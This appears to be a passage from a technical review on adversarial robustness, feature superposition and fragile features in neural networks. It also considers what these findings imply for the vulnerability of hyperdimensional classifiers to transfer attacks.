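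They also studied four versions of ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs. One was an ordinary version, and other researchers had trained the other three against attacks of increasing size. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a long learned list. For a given number of directions, it rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but other changes in the outputs could also make them easier to rebuild.

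By a different measure, robust networks do not always use fewer features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's directions. Adversarial training raised the estimate on simple tasks with ample capacity and lowered it on complex tasks or in smaller networks.

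Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they were unable to test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a paper on language models, still describes it as an open question whether forcing features to be more orthogonal would reduce vulnerability. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues considered it unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

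### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but can be erased or reversed by a small change to the input. In this account, the weakness would remain even if every feature had its own dimension.

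In an experiment that supports this, they altered images to make a network see a wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful on real data. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks on overlapping features would also contain traces of useful ones. Elhage and colleagues ask whether superposition might cause fragile features.

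The two explanations may be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, making 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2) to represent fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

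Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store and less superposition. If so, lower superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. But the experiment's design almost guarantees that the network will drop the weak features. The permitted attack was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore outweigh any weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring it. Fragile features in real data may be much more useful for classification.

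### What carries over to hyperdimensional classifiers

Some researchers see close parallels between neural networks and hyperdimensional computing. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, by Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, reports experiments indicating that the language model GPT-2 uses operations similar to bundling and binding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets parts of language models in the same way. But systems that store information in the same way may not be equally vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on how much the vectors overlap and how the system reads them.

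Random hypervectors overlap far less than the directions in the toy networks. Consider a random projection of a 784-pixel image without the sign step, with plain sums as class hypervectors and dot products for the comparison. Crosstalk makes the difference between two class scores more sensitive to the most harmful change in the image. Compared with exactly orthogonal vectors, the sensitivity increases by a factor of about

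√(1 + 783/D)

This is an increase of only 4% with 10,000 components, but 34% with 1,000. With 64 random components, the factor would be 3.6.

Such a classifier would still be vulnerable without crosstalk. Even with exactly orthogonal vectors, an attacker can make many small changes in brightness along the most harmful direction, which is the difference between the average training images of the two classes. Orthogonal directions eliminated adversarial examples in Stevinson and colleagues' task because adding up the evidence was the correct rule by definition. People recognise digits by shape, so a classifier that compares average brightness can be wrong even without crosstalk. For long random hypervectors, the fragile-feature explanation therefore seems to fit better than superposition.

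The results on transfer attacks apply more directly. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two linear networks have the same most efficient attacks if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's. They also trained networks on datasets that differed in how classes occurred together. When the data did not determine the arrangement of directions, 5% of attacks transferred between networks, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

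Two sets of random high-dimensional hypervectors are nearly rotated copies of each other, because all their vectors have the same length and, within each set, are almost at right angles to one another. This supports the earlier conclusion that secret random vectors give little protection against attacks that go clearly past the boundary.

Short trained vectors are more like the toy networks, since training sets their directions and hundreds of pixels must share a few dozen components. Yang, Duan and colleagues attacked models with 64 components, which then failed on every image they had previously classified correctly. This is consistent with an effect of superposition, but the patterns those models learned could equally explain it.

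A researcher could test whether crosstalk matters by replacing the random position vectors with orthogonal ones, training on the same images and repeating the same attack. This is possible because 10,000 dimensions have room for 784 exactly orthogonal vectors. If crosstalk matters, the attack should need larger changes to succeed than it did with random vectors, and the difference should be greater with 1,000 components than with 10,000.
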